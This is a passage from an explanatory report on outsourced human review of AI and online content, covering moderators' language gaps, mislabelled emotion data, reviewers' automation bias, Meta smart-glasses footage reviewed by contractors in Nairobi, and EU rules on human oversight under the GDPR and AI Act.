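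Training there could last about a month. Moderators had to memorise policies, then pass one test on the policies and another on dialects. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur's later comparison of all four languages, *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), puts the usual length at two weeks, and moderators described both tests as easy. Trainers mostly used Western examples, such as the pages of American celebrities. Meta says that reviewers get extensive initial training and regular tests afterwards. Both accounts may be accurate, since a long course on the rules would not teach a Tunisian moderator Kuwaiti slang.

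For the Kiswahili study, Elswah interviewed 23 people and surveyed 143. The contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to judge posts from across East Africa. Former Meta moderators also had to judge English posts from the United States, Norway and elsewhere. Kenyan moderators are well placed to understand Kenyan posts, and they work offshore from the users only when they judge posts from other countries.

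Another problem is that rules matched to each country are harder to remember. TikTok allowed videos about khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, from Kenya but not from Tanzania, and divided the Middle East and North Africa into three regions with different rules on clothing. Its moderators often forgot which rule applied where. Meta, X and YouTube generally apply the same policies everywhere. Uniform policies are easier to learn and give governments less opportunity to dictate what people may post, but they fit some places badly.

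Translation made moderation worse in the other two languages, Tamil and Quechua. Moderators in South Asia reviewed English machine translations of Tamil posts without being told the original language. For Quechua, which is spoken in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia, moderators applied rules that had been translated from English to Spanish to Quechua. They let some abuse through because the Quechua insult had no Spanish equivalent on the list. Some users noticed and posted things in Quechua that a platform would probably have removed in Spanish.

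Some of these errors would have happened wherever the moderators were. American policies didn't list caste as a protected characteristic, so Tamil speakers complained that caste-based harassment stayed up. A moderator who applied such a policy correctly would leave the harassment up and be scored as fully accurate.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, has moderators review posts from their own countries. Many of the people Elswah interviewed praised the results, but Elswah did not measure whether the platform's decisions are more accurate. JamiiForums has about three million users and relies mainly on people for moderation, which would be expensive for a company the size of Meta.

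### Arabic and Hebrew during the 2021 conflict

Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine its moderation during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. BSR's review, published in 2022, drew on internal data, individual cases and interviews with Meta's staff and affected people. BSR had better access than outside researchers usually get, but it published no error rates because the data wasn't reliable enough and nobody knew how many posts in each country had broken the rules.

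BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers in the area. Meta missed more violations in Hebrew, though both errors occurred in both languages. BSR concluded that Meta's policies and practices had affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently, but did not find that Meta or its employees intended to discriminate.

Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Its Arabic software was probably also less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because Meta had trained it on reviewers' past decisions, including their mistakes. Most Hebrew speakers live in Israel, so reviewers generally understood the context of Hebrew posts, but Meta had no software to detect hostile speech in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and outsourced moderators in the weeks before the fighting. Cases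 then rose as much as tenfold on the busiest days, and Meta had too few reviewers in both languages.

One outsourced error affected far more people than a single moderator's decision could. An outsourced worker for Meta added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US government sanctions list, which named an armed group called the Al-Aqsa Brigade. As a result, Meta hid the hashtag from search results. People were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, where Israeli police had just confronted worshippers.

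Better knowledge of the region might have prevented the error, but so might requiring a second person to approve each new term. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff carry out such a check. It also found that users who didn't appeal a wrongful removal kept the penalty on their accounts, which could reduce the audience for their later posts.

In November 2024, Meta introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to know the dialect. In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) says it expects fewer errors but reports no results. Meta could measure how much language matching helped by comparing audited decisions from before and after the change, provided it accounted for differences between the posts in the two periods.

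### Labels for emotions

In 2020, Demszky and colleagues at Google and elsewhere published GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 comments from Reddit, whose culture is largely American. Native English speakers in India labelled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions, such as annoyance or gratitude, or marked it neutral. Three people labelled most comments, and two more joined when the first three had no label in common. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94 per cent of the comments, but three or more agreed on only 31 per cent.

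In 2022 Edwin Chen published an audit, *30% of Google's Reddit Emotions Dataset is Mislabeled*. Workers for his company, Surge AI, examined 1,000 comments from the dataset and found serious labelling errors in 308. One was "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite.", which the dataset labelled as love. Chen blamed the original raters' unfamiliarity with American idiom and internet slang, and Google's decision to show them the comments without context, such as which forum each came from.

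Surge AI sells data labelling, so it had a commercial interest in finding that a competitor's cheaper-looking method had failed. Its workers were also judging whether existing labels were reasonable, and it is easier to reject a label firmly after being told that the company suspects errors. Still, anyone can read the examples, and several of the labels are plainly wrong.

The audit doesn't show how much of the problem came from using raters in India. Americans who saw the same comments without context might have missed some of the sarcasm too. A fair test would need four groups of raters, one with context and one without in each country. Google's researchers had some reason to expect good work from raters in India, because earlier research had found that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion in recorded speech in broadly similar ways. But recognising anger in a voice doesn't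 require knowing Reddit users' attitudes, as labelling their comments sometimes does.

### Who finds a post toxic

Annotators in one country can disagree just as sharply. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked Americans about their beliefs and had them rate posts for toxicity. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to give that rating to posts in African American English, the dialect that many Black Americans speak. A company that replaced its annotators abroad with Americans would therefore still have to decide which Americans to use.

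Instructions can help. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues gave similar annotators the same task and found that they were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they were first told that it was probably in African American English.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compared how people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged the same 1,580 posts in English. All five countries' majority labels matched on only 56 per cent of the posts, and the two countries furthest apart disagreed on 26 per cent, so sharing a language isn't enough to get the same labels. But the study measured disagreement, not accuracy. A Singaporean who finds a post hateful when most Americans don't is wrong only if the platform has decided to follow American judgments.

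That choice belongs to the client company. If it wants to know whether Kenyan users would find a post threatening, the right people to ask are Kenyan annotators, not Californians. The reverse is true if it is testing a product for Californians. Averaging everyone's answers can hide the difference between groups, especially when one is much smaller.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

Like the Brazilian fact-checkers who used ChatGPT for their Meta tasks, other workers have used language models to do theirs. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. From keystrokes and software that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model.

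Only 44 workers took part, and people would naturally give a summarising task to a chatbot. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of workers used one. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. These experiments date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how many workers use the much better models available now. They also did not establish that workers abroad use AI more than others.

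Using AI can make labels more accurate. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared labels from ChatGPT and from crowd workers with trained annotators' labels on tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average, so a worker who secretly used it for that job would probably have produced more accurate labels.

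Using a chatbot to label posts does harm when the client needs an independent check. If ten workers give the same post to the same chatbot, they may agree almost perfectly, but the client is paying ten people for one opinion. A high kappa, which measures agreement between labelers, would then be a warning sign. Workers who paste users' private messages into an outside chatbot also create a privacy problem, however good the labels are.

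### Reviewers who trust the machine

Clients often show reviewers a machine's suggestion. This saves time when the suggestion is right, but it also encourages automation bias. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested the effect of a language model's suggestions on 410 annotators doing subjective labelling tasks. Annotators who saw the suggestions worked no faster, but they were more confident and often adopted the suggestions. Their labels shifted enough to make the model look more accurate when it was tested against them.

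In a larger experiment for *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI-generated annotations and varied how much work it took to reject one. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. A moderator with a strict time limit faces the same incentive, because agreeing with the software takes one click, while disagreeing may mean finding the right rule and giving a reason.

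Training doesn't reliably stop people from being misled by AI errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. All of them diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model, but the researchers inserted errors into some of the advice given to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and diagnosis is harder than most moderation, but the participants were qualified professionals who knew that AI makes mistakes.

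Companies can test reviewers for automation bias by secretly including items with deliberately wrong software suggestions. An ordinary accuracy score may not reveal this bias at all, because a reviewer who accepts every suggestion scores as well as the software. The share of the software's errors that reviewers catch is a much better measure of whether human oversight is working.

### Whether being offshore lowers accuracy

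To isolate the effect of location on accuracy, a company would have to give workers in two countries the same posts, training, time and instructions. The workers would need to know the relevant language and dialect equally well, and whoever scored their answers must not know which country each answer came from. No published study appears to have done all of this for content moderation, chatbot ratings or remote assistance.

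The most direct comparison of offshore and American workers is old. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) gave workers on an online labour market the same instructions and questions about a website's content, and tried many ways of motivating them. Workers in India did significantly worse than Americans under every incentive. However, the workers were untrained freelancers, and the study did not control for their English or their familiarity with American websites. It is therefore weak evidence about Indian graduates who have a month's training and work in an office with colleagues they can ask.

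The evidence that favours workers abroad mostly concerns language. Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), cited by Elswah, found that annotators are usually better at identifying their own Arabic dialect and more likely to confuse unfamiliar ones. For a Moroccan post, that favours a moderator in Casablanca over a Lebanese Arabic speaker in California. It doesn't show that the Moroccan moderator would also do better on an American post, and Meta's contractors in Africa had to judge both kinds.

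The wrong answer from Waymo's agent in Michigan also doesn't settle whether location affects accuracy. Studies of moderators and annotators suggest that language, context and instructions affect their answers, and a company can get these wrong in any country. Offshore work makes some of these mistakes more likely, because a contractor hires people who live near its office and then gives them posts from elsewhere. Location may also have an effect of its own, since someone who has never lived among the users may miss things that no training course covers.

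Meta could use its own records to help show how accurate outsourced moderation is. BSR recommended that it assess how accurately its internal and outsourced teams enforce the policy on dangerous organisations in Arabic, and assess software and people separately. Comparing the teams wouldn't isolate the effect of location, because internal teams may have easier cases or more time, but auditors could give both the same sample of posts. In its final update, Meta counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented but gives no accuracy figures for either team.

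## Private camera footage reviewed by workers abroad

In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that annotators at Sama in Nairobi were reviewing recordings from Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which look like ordinary glasses but have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant. Some recordings showed people undressing, using the bathroom, having sex or entering credit card details, according to WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026). The complaint is that the annotators saw the recordings at all, whether or not they labelled them correctly.

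### What the newspapers reported

The reporters, Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom, met one worker at a Nairobi hotel. Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026) reproduces a passage in which they wrote that he was nervous because he could lose everything if his employer found out. A worker who had watched people undress and use the bathroom believed that those people had not realised the camera was on. The worker was guessing about strangers, but the guess is reasonable for most of what the workers described. Interviews also can't show what share of the recordings was intimate.

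Meta doesn't dispute that contractors look at users' recordings. According to WeeTracker, the company told the newspapers that contractors review data people share with its AI, and that this data is "first filtered" to protect privacy. Meta's terms for its AI services warn that it may review people's interactions with the assistant, and that a person may do this, but the warning doesn't mention Kenya.

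Accounts differ on whether wearers had a choice. Fortune (2026) wrote in March that the footage came from people who had opted into sharing data for AI training. The Swedish investigation found that wearers could not switch off the processing. Both could be true, because the assistant can't identify a plant for a wearer unless Meta's computers process the image. Whether Meta may also keep the image and show it to an annotator depends on the country and the settings.

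The filtering was supposed to blur faces, but Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* says it failed often enough to leave people identifiable. Software has to detect a face before blurring it, so it is likely to miss faces that are badly lit, turned away or half out of the picture. Even perfect face blurring would leave a tattoo, a bank card or the inside of someone's bedroom visible.

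Blind people use the glasses to read labels and find their way around, and Meta gave 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland in July 2026. Human review is useful because if the assistant misreads a medicine label, somebody has to notice the error before Meta can correct it. But Meta could do much of this review with recordings from paid volunteers, or ask wearers each time whether it may keep a picture.

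### One picture, from Madrid to Nairobi and back

Suppose a woman in Madrid is wearing the glasses in her bathroom and asks, "Hey Meta, which of these is the painkiller?" Her sister has just stepped out of the shower and is visible in the mirror.

Wearers of Meta's glasses once had to ask the assistant explicitly to look before it took a picture, but an update let ordinary questions trigger the camera. UploadVR points out that this made unintended pictures more likely when the glasses wrongly detect the wake phrase. Hamburg's data protection authority tested this and found such errors rare, mostly involving similar words such as "metamorphosis". Still, if a million wearers each set off the camera by accident once a year, Meta would receive about 2,700 unintended pictures a day.

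The sister gets little warning that she is being filmed. The Hamburg authority reported on 10 September 2026 that the recording light on the first version of the glasses glows only dimly when the wearer consults the assistant, and that on the second version it doesn't come on at all for these requests (PPC Land, 2026).

The picture then goes to Meta's servers, and the assistant answers. In the EU, Meta may also use the exchange for training unless the wearer has opted out. If Meta selects the exchange, software filters the picture and an annotator in Nairobi might draw a box around each bottle and label it. According to The Decoder, for another of its vision models, SAM 3, Meta had AI suggest the outlines and had people and other AI systems correct them. The glasses' pictures may go through a similar process, though nobody has shown that they do.

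Training adjusts the model slightly towards the annotator's answer, as it did with Sama's labels for OpenAI, so the next person who holds up two bottles may get a better answer. Deleting the original picture after training won't undo its effect on the model.

| Step | Wearer | Sister |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the picture | Asked for it | Not asked, and may see no light |
| Sending it to Meta | Accepted this by using the assistant | Not asked |
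| Keeping it for training | Agreed only in the sense of not opting out | Can object only afterwards, if she finds out |
| Showing it to an annotator | Accepted terms that mention human review | Not asked |
| Training the model | As above | Not asked |

Deleting data after changing one's mind is also harder than it looks. Hamburg's investigators found that when users deleted chats in the app, the same requests remained in a separate voice log under another menu. Withdrawing permission to store voice recordings stopped new ones from being stored but did not delete the old ones.

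The annotators' consent is doubtful too. Sama's workers had presumably agreed to label images, but they called this material horrific and traumatising, according to BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*.

The example is set in Madrid so that European law applies. Digital Watch says that EU users' data went to Kenya, but the newspapers' reporting did not establish where the filmed people lived. The workers described videos. According to UploadVR, Live AI, the continuous mode that can send video to the assistant, was available only in the United States and Canada. If the worst recordings came from that mode, many of the people in them may have had no claim under European law.

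### Who answers under European data protection law

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If Meta chose to train its models on the glasses' pictures and hired Sama to label them, Meta is the controller and Sama is the processor. Meta may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and must have a contract with them that covers security and confidentiality.

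A controller remains responsible for personal data when it hires a contractor to process it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a regulator can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to. A person who suffers damage, including distress, can seek compensation from either company. If both were responsible, each can be liable for the whole amount, and they can then divide it between themselves. In the Kenyan employment cases, by contrast, the moderators have spent years arguing over whether Meta was their employer.

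Sending the data abroad adds duties. The European Commission can issue an adequacy decision, which finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Kenya doesn't have one, so a company sending European data there normally needs another safeguard, usually standard contract clauses written by the Commission. The company also has to check that Kenyan law won't prevent the contractor from following those clauses. These rules apply even if the file stays on a server in Ireland and the annotator only views it from Nairobi.

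The standard clauses partly make up for the injured person's lack of a contract with the outsourcing firm. People whose data is transferred can enforce many of the clauses themselves and ask for a copy with business secrets removed. The main contract between Meta and Sama could still remain private.

But the clauses can't make an unlawful use lawful. Meta first needs a legal basis for using the picture, and the Hamburg authority concluded that it generally has none for bystanders. Bystanders can't give informed consent to something they don't know is happening. Meta also usually can't rely on its legitimate interest in improving its product, because bystanders have no relationship with the company and no practical way to object in advance. A Cologne court accepted the legitimate-interest argument in 2025, but that case concerned public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users, who could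 opt out. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarises Hamburg's conclusion the same way.

The Hamburg authority also holds the wearer responsible. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, such as filming a child's birthday party, but in the authority's view the exemption ends once Meta uses the recording for training, and the wearer and Meta become joint controllers. On this reasoning, the woman in Madrid shares legal responsibility for her sister's picture with a company whose training process she can't see. That seems harsh on someone who never found the opt-out, and regulators would do more good by pursuing Meta, which can change the setting for everyone.

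### Complaints, inquiries and lawsuits

American customers sued Meta in federal court soon after the Swedish reports. *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (The News International, 2026) reports that their lawyers amended the complaint on 31 August 2026 to cover bystanders. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a proposed class of millions of people. Clarkson, one of the lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that the firm had heard from many people who had never bought the glasses but had encountered someone recording them.

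Bystanders never accepted Meta's terms, so Meta can't argue, as it can with customers, that they agreed to human review. But their claims would be very hard to prove. Someone who saw a stranger's glasses pointed at them on a train doesn't know whether the glasses were recording, let alone whether anyone in Nairobi watched the footage. Only Meta's records could settle that, and lawyers could demand them only if the court let the case proceed far enough.

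Kenya's data protection commissioner is investigating as well. The Oversight Lab, a digital rights group led by the moderators' lawyer Mercy Mutemi, petitioned the office on 6 March. It asked whether people in the recordings knew that their data could end up in Kenya, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta’s smart glasses footage investigated*. The office replied in a letter dated 31 March that it had already begun investigating and would publish its findings, The Standard reported. The letter, as quoted by Nation, covers both the glasses and the use of personal data to train Meta's AI. The commissioner has apparently not announced an outcome.

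This inquiry may be the most useful for establishing what happened in the office. Kenya's data protection law applies to companies that process data in Kenya, even if the people in the pictures live elsewhere. The commissioner can also reach Sama's premises and former staff far more easily than a regulator in Dublin or Hamburg can. As in the Ethiopian case against Meta, sending the work to Nairobi gave Kenyan authorities a reason to get involved.

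Members of the European Parliament have pressed the Commission for answers about the Kenyan reviews, but most of the other European action concerns secret filming. PPC Land reports no fine or order from the Hamburg authority, and its account of the authority's report doesn't mention annotators in Kenya. In August the German group HateAid filed a criminal complaint in Frankfurt against Meta, the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands and several retailers. HateAid argues in *Big Brother is watching* (2026) that selling a camera disguised as normal glasses is itself an offence. The French regulator, CNIL, says in *Smart glasses* that it has an action plan and wants to work with its European counterparts. An EU watchdog has also called for clear recording warnings, according to the headline of The Standard's *EU watchdog says smart glasses must give 'clear warnings' when recording*.

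A brighter light would help the person on the train, but not a wearer who knows the camera is on and doesn't realize that an annotator may see the picture.

In October, US senators asked Meta to explain how it was reducing the privacy risks of its AI glasses, according to *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (Dent, 2026). TechCentral's *The world is getting nervous about smart glasses* (2026) reported that by late November the glasses faced bans, court action and criminal investigations in various countries as they went on sale in South Africa.

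### The robot vacuum pictures

In a similar case, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review in December 2022 that pictures taken inside people's homes by test versions of iRobot's Roomba robot vacuum had reached private groups on Facebook and other sites. One showed a woman sitting on a toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI for labelling, and workers in Venezuela had posted them in 2020 in groups where they discussed their tasks.

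iRobot said the pictures came from modified development robots that it had never sold. The people who had them at home were employees or paid testers who had signed agreements, and the robots carried a sticker saying that they were recording video. iRobot also said it would stop working with the provider responsible for the leak.

On paper, that was far better consent than a bystander gives to being filmed by a pair of glasses. Yet several testers later told Guo that they felt misled because they had expected software, not strangers, to look at the pictures. A "recording" sticker doesn't show who will watch. Children and visitors in the house might not have signed anything.

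In Venezuela, workers caused the leak by sharing the pictures, even if some only wanted advice on a difficult label. In Nairobi, by contrast, the reported breach was the review itself, and the public learned of it because workers described what they had seen. A client that responds to both cases with stricter secrecy will prevent some leaks, but it will also make workers less likely to warn the public about future breaches.

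### Why a breach is easier to pursue than a wrong decision

To prove that a moderator wrongly removed a shopkeeper's page, someone has to establish what the right decision was, and reasonable people may disagree. A privacy claim doesn't depend on whether the annotator labelled the pill bottles correctly. If Meta had no legal basis for showing the sister's picture to a contractor, it broke the law as soon as the annotator opened the file.

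The claimant also doesn't need to find the annotator. The GDPR entitles people to know who has received their data, and in 2023 the Court of Justice held that they can usually demand the recipients' names, not just categories such as "service providers". A wearer in Madrid could ask Meta whether Sama had received her pictures. Sama moderators in Africa used the same right of access to get copies of their contracts. Regulators can also investigate without a complaint from any victim, as Kenya's commissioner said it was doing in its inquiry.

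Someone harmed by a wrong decision has fewer of these tools, though European law gives people a right to human review of certain automated decisions. The difference is smaller in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law.

The sister's main difficulty is finding out what happened. Unlike the shopkeeper, who knows that the page has gone, she has no reason to suspect that anyone in Nairobi has seen her. Even if she did, Meta might not be able to find her picture without a name attached, and she would probably not want to send the company a photograph of herself to help it search. Her legal rights are strong but depend on somebody inside the process speaking up.

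### What happened to the workers

Anonymity is the only protection the Nairobi workers are known to have had. Other Sama staff had signed secrecy agreements that outlasted their jobs. Kenya's Bribery Act protects people who report bribery, but not an annotator who reports a privacy breach. Under Kenyan employment law, a worker's complaint against an employer is not a fair reason for dismissal, but that rule less clearly covers talking to a foreign newspaper about a client's customers.

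The EU's whistleblower directive looks more promising. It covers breaches of data protection law and extends to people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects some people who go straight to the press, for instance if they would risk retaliation by reporting to an authority. But European governments enforce it, and they would struggle to make an employer in Nairobi reinstate a fired worker.

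Most of the workers lost their jobs through redundancy rather than individual dismissal. On 16 April 2026, about seven weeks after the Swedish reports, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* reported that Sama was issuing redundancy notices after trying and failing to keep the work. Sama promised counselling and help with the transition, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

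The timing suggests that the publicity contributed, but it doesn't prove that Meta was punishing anyone. A client has a legitimate reason to worry about security when it learns that its contractor's staff are describing customers' private recordings to reporters. Most of the 1,108 workers had presumably never spoken to a journalist. Their colleagues elsewhere could still conclude that the whole office may lose its work if someone exposes a client, and rules against individual retaliation don't address that risk.

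Workers who copy a recording to prove such a breach expose the person in it again, as the Venezuelan workers did, and may break the law themselves. If they only describe it, the company can say that they are exaggerating. They could instead give a regulator the file's number and the time they opened it, so that the regulator can demand the recording from Meta. Meta could also give annotators a button that withdraws an intimate picture and alerts its privacy staff, and forbid contractors from penalising people who use it. At present, contacting the client can be risky, as the Sama quality analyst who emailed Facebook found.

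Sama said in April that it would continue annotation and model evaluation. On 9 November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was winding down and selling its assets. The liquidation should matter more to workers with claims against Sama, who may have to compete with its other creditors, than to the people in the recordings, who can pursue Meta. It also makes the Kenyan investigation more urgent, because Sama's records of who opened which files could disappear with the company.

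## European rules on who may oversee AI

The EU law that gives the sister in Madrid a claim over her picture also limits which decisions companies can leave entirely to software. Other European laws set out the skills and powers that AI overseers must have, and another makes large platforms count their moderators. None of these laws requires an overseer to be in Europe, whereas California will require remote drivers to be in the United States.

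### The overseer in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys loan-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. The rest serve purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, education, credit assessment, policing and border control. Most of the systems in the earlier cases aren't on that list, which omits content moderation and restaurant orders. Road vehicles come mainly under separate safety rules. The list does include software that evaluates workers' performance, so an outsourcing firm in Barcelona that used AI to score its moderators would have to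 arrange human oversight of the scores.

A company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), which it published for comment in May. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the guidelines as stating that adding a person "has no effect on the classification". Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for.

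Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
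- stop the system safely.

Human oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system works. The provider builds some of them, such as a stop button, into the system and leaves others to the deployer.

The weakest requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the one on awareness of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, because a reviewer can be aware of the tendency and still accept wrong suggestions. A provider might meet the requirement with an on-screen warning. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of the system's errors overseers must catch.

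The EU AI Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because a second reviewer who has seen the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

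Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep any logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about them. A deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

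### When the duties begin

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The December 2027 date applies to credit assessment, as the National Law Review confirms. A bank with no competent overseer for its loan software is therefore not yet breaking Article 26.

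Some banks may have much longer to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a rule that exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date until their design changes significantly. A bank that installs loan software in November 2027 could perhaps use it for years without complying. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems haven't changed. There is a case for sparing companies the cost of rebuilding working software, but assigning a trained person to oversee it doesn't require a rebuild.

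Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires providers and deployers of any AI system, not just high-risk ones, to support AI literacy among their staff and "other persons" who operate AI on their behalf. That phrase is broad enough to include a contractor's reviewers in Manila. The July amendment weakened this duty. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level.

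### Whether the overseers can be abroad

Articles 14 and 26 don't stop a deployer from giving the work to an outsourcing firm abroad. Article 26 requires "natural persons" (human beings) but doesn't specify who employs them. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, as the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. If the reviewers see personal data, the rules on transfers abroad apply, as they do to the recordings from Meta's glasses. Banking supervisors expect a bank that outsources an important function to remain fully responsible for it and to keep the right to inspect the contractor.

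It is difficult to prove that the arrangement works. Under Article 26, the deployer is responsible for the competence, training, authority and support of people it may never have met. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who is supposed to review decisions, but not whether they are able to do so, for example whether a reviewer in Manila can read a Spanish payslip.

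Authority is probably the hardest of the four to prove. A contract can state that reviewers may overrule the software, but they will rarely do so if the outsourcing firm counts every disagreement as an error or sets a time limit too short for them to disagree. Sama's moderators in Nairobi had the power to decide, but their quality score rewarded them for guessing what someone else would decide. An inspector would therefore need to see the targets and scoring rules as well as the contract.

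Two documents suggest better evidence. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission-hosted discussion site Futurium, recommends being able to show what the reviewer saw at the time, including the software's confidence score and the model version. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, recommends testing people after training and adding a "forced error mode", which deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice. The guideline isn't binding, but a bank whose reviewers in Manila caught 80 per cent of the planted errors would have a stronger case than one with reviewers at its Madrid headquarters and no test results.

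AESIA's guide is less helpful on who is to blame. One passage gives final responsibility to people at the provider and the deployer, and another gives it to whoever interacts with the system. A contractor might use the second passage to blame an individual reviewer. That wouldn't help the bank, because Article 26 puts the duty on the deployer.

### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, entitles people not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't apply if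 a human really makes the decision, which gives companies a reason to put a person into the process. As a result, companies and the people they turn down often disagree about how much the human did.

The most useful case on this involves four drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that software only flagged the drivers, and that two members of its risk team then investigated each case. The team was in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's version of events because the drivers hadn't contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

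The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different result in April 2023. It found that Uber hadn't shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's summary. The software's decisions therefore counted as solely automated, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that the ruling on automated decisions favoured only three of the four drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth in person before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible.

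The court objected to the lack of evidence, not to the reviewers' location in Poland. Uber's internal rules required the team to look beyond the software's signal, but the company couldn't explain how anyone had done so for these three drivers. BDK Advokati concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An interview isn't always necessary, but it leaves evidence that the reviewer did more than accept the software's signal.

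In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and low customer ratings. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found no human intervention in these decisions, so the fine doesn't help determine how much intervention is enough. The complaint behind the fine dates from 2020 and represented more than 170 drivers. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) reports that Uber disagrees with the decision, says its policies include human reviews, and will appeal.

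In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. If a bank normally follows the score, having an employee sign the loan refusal doesn't take the score out of Article 22 of the GDPR.

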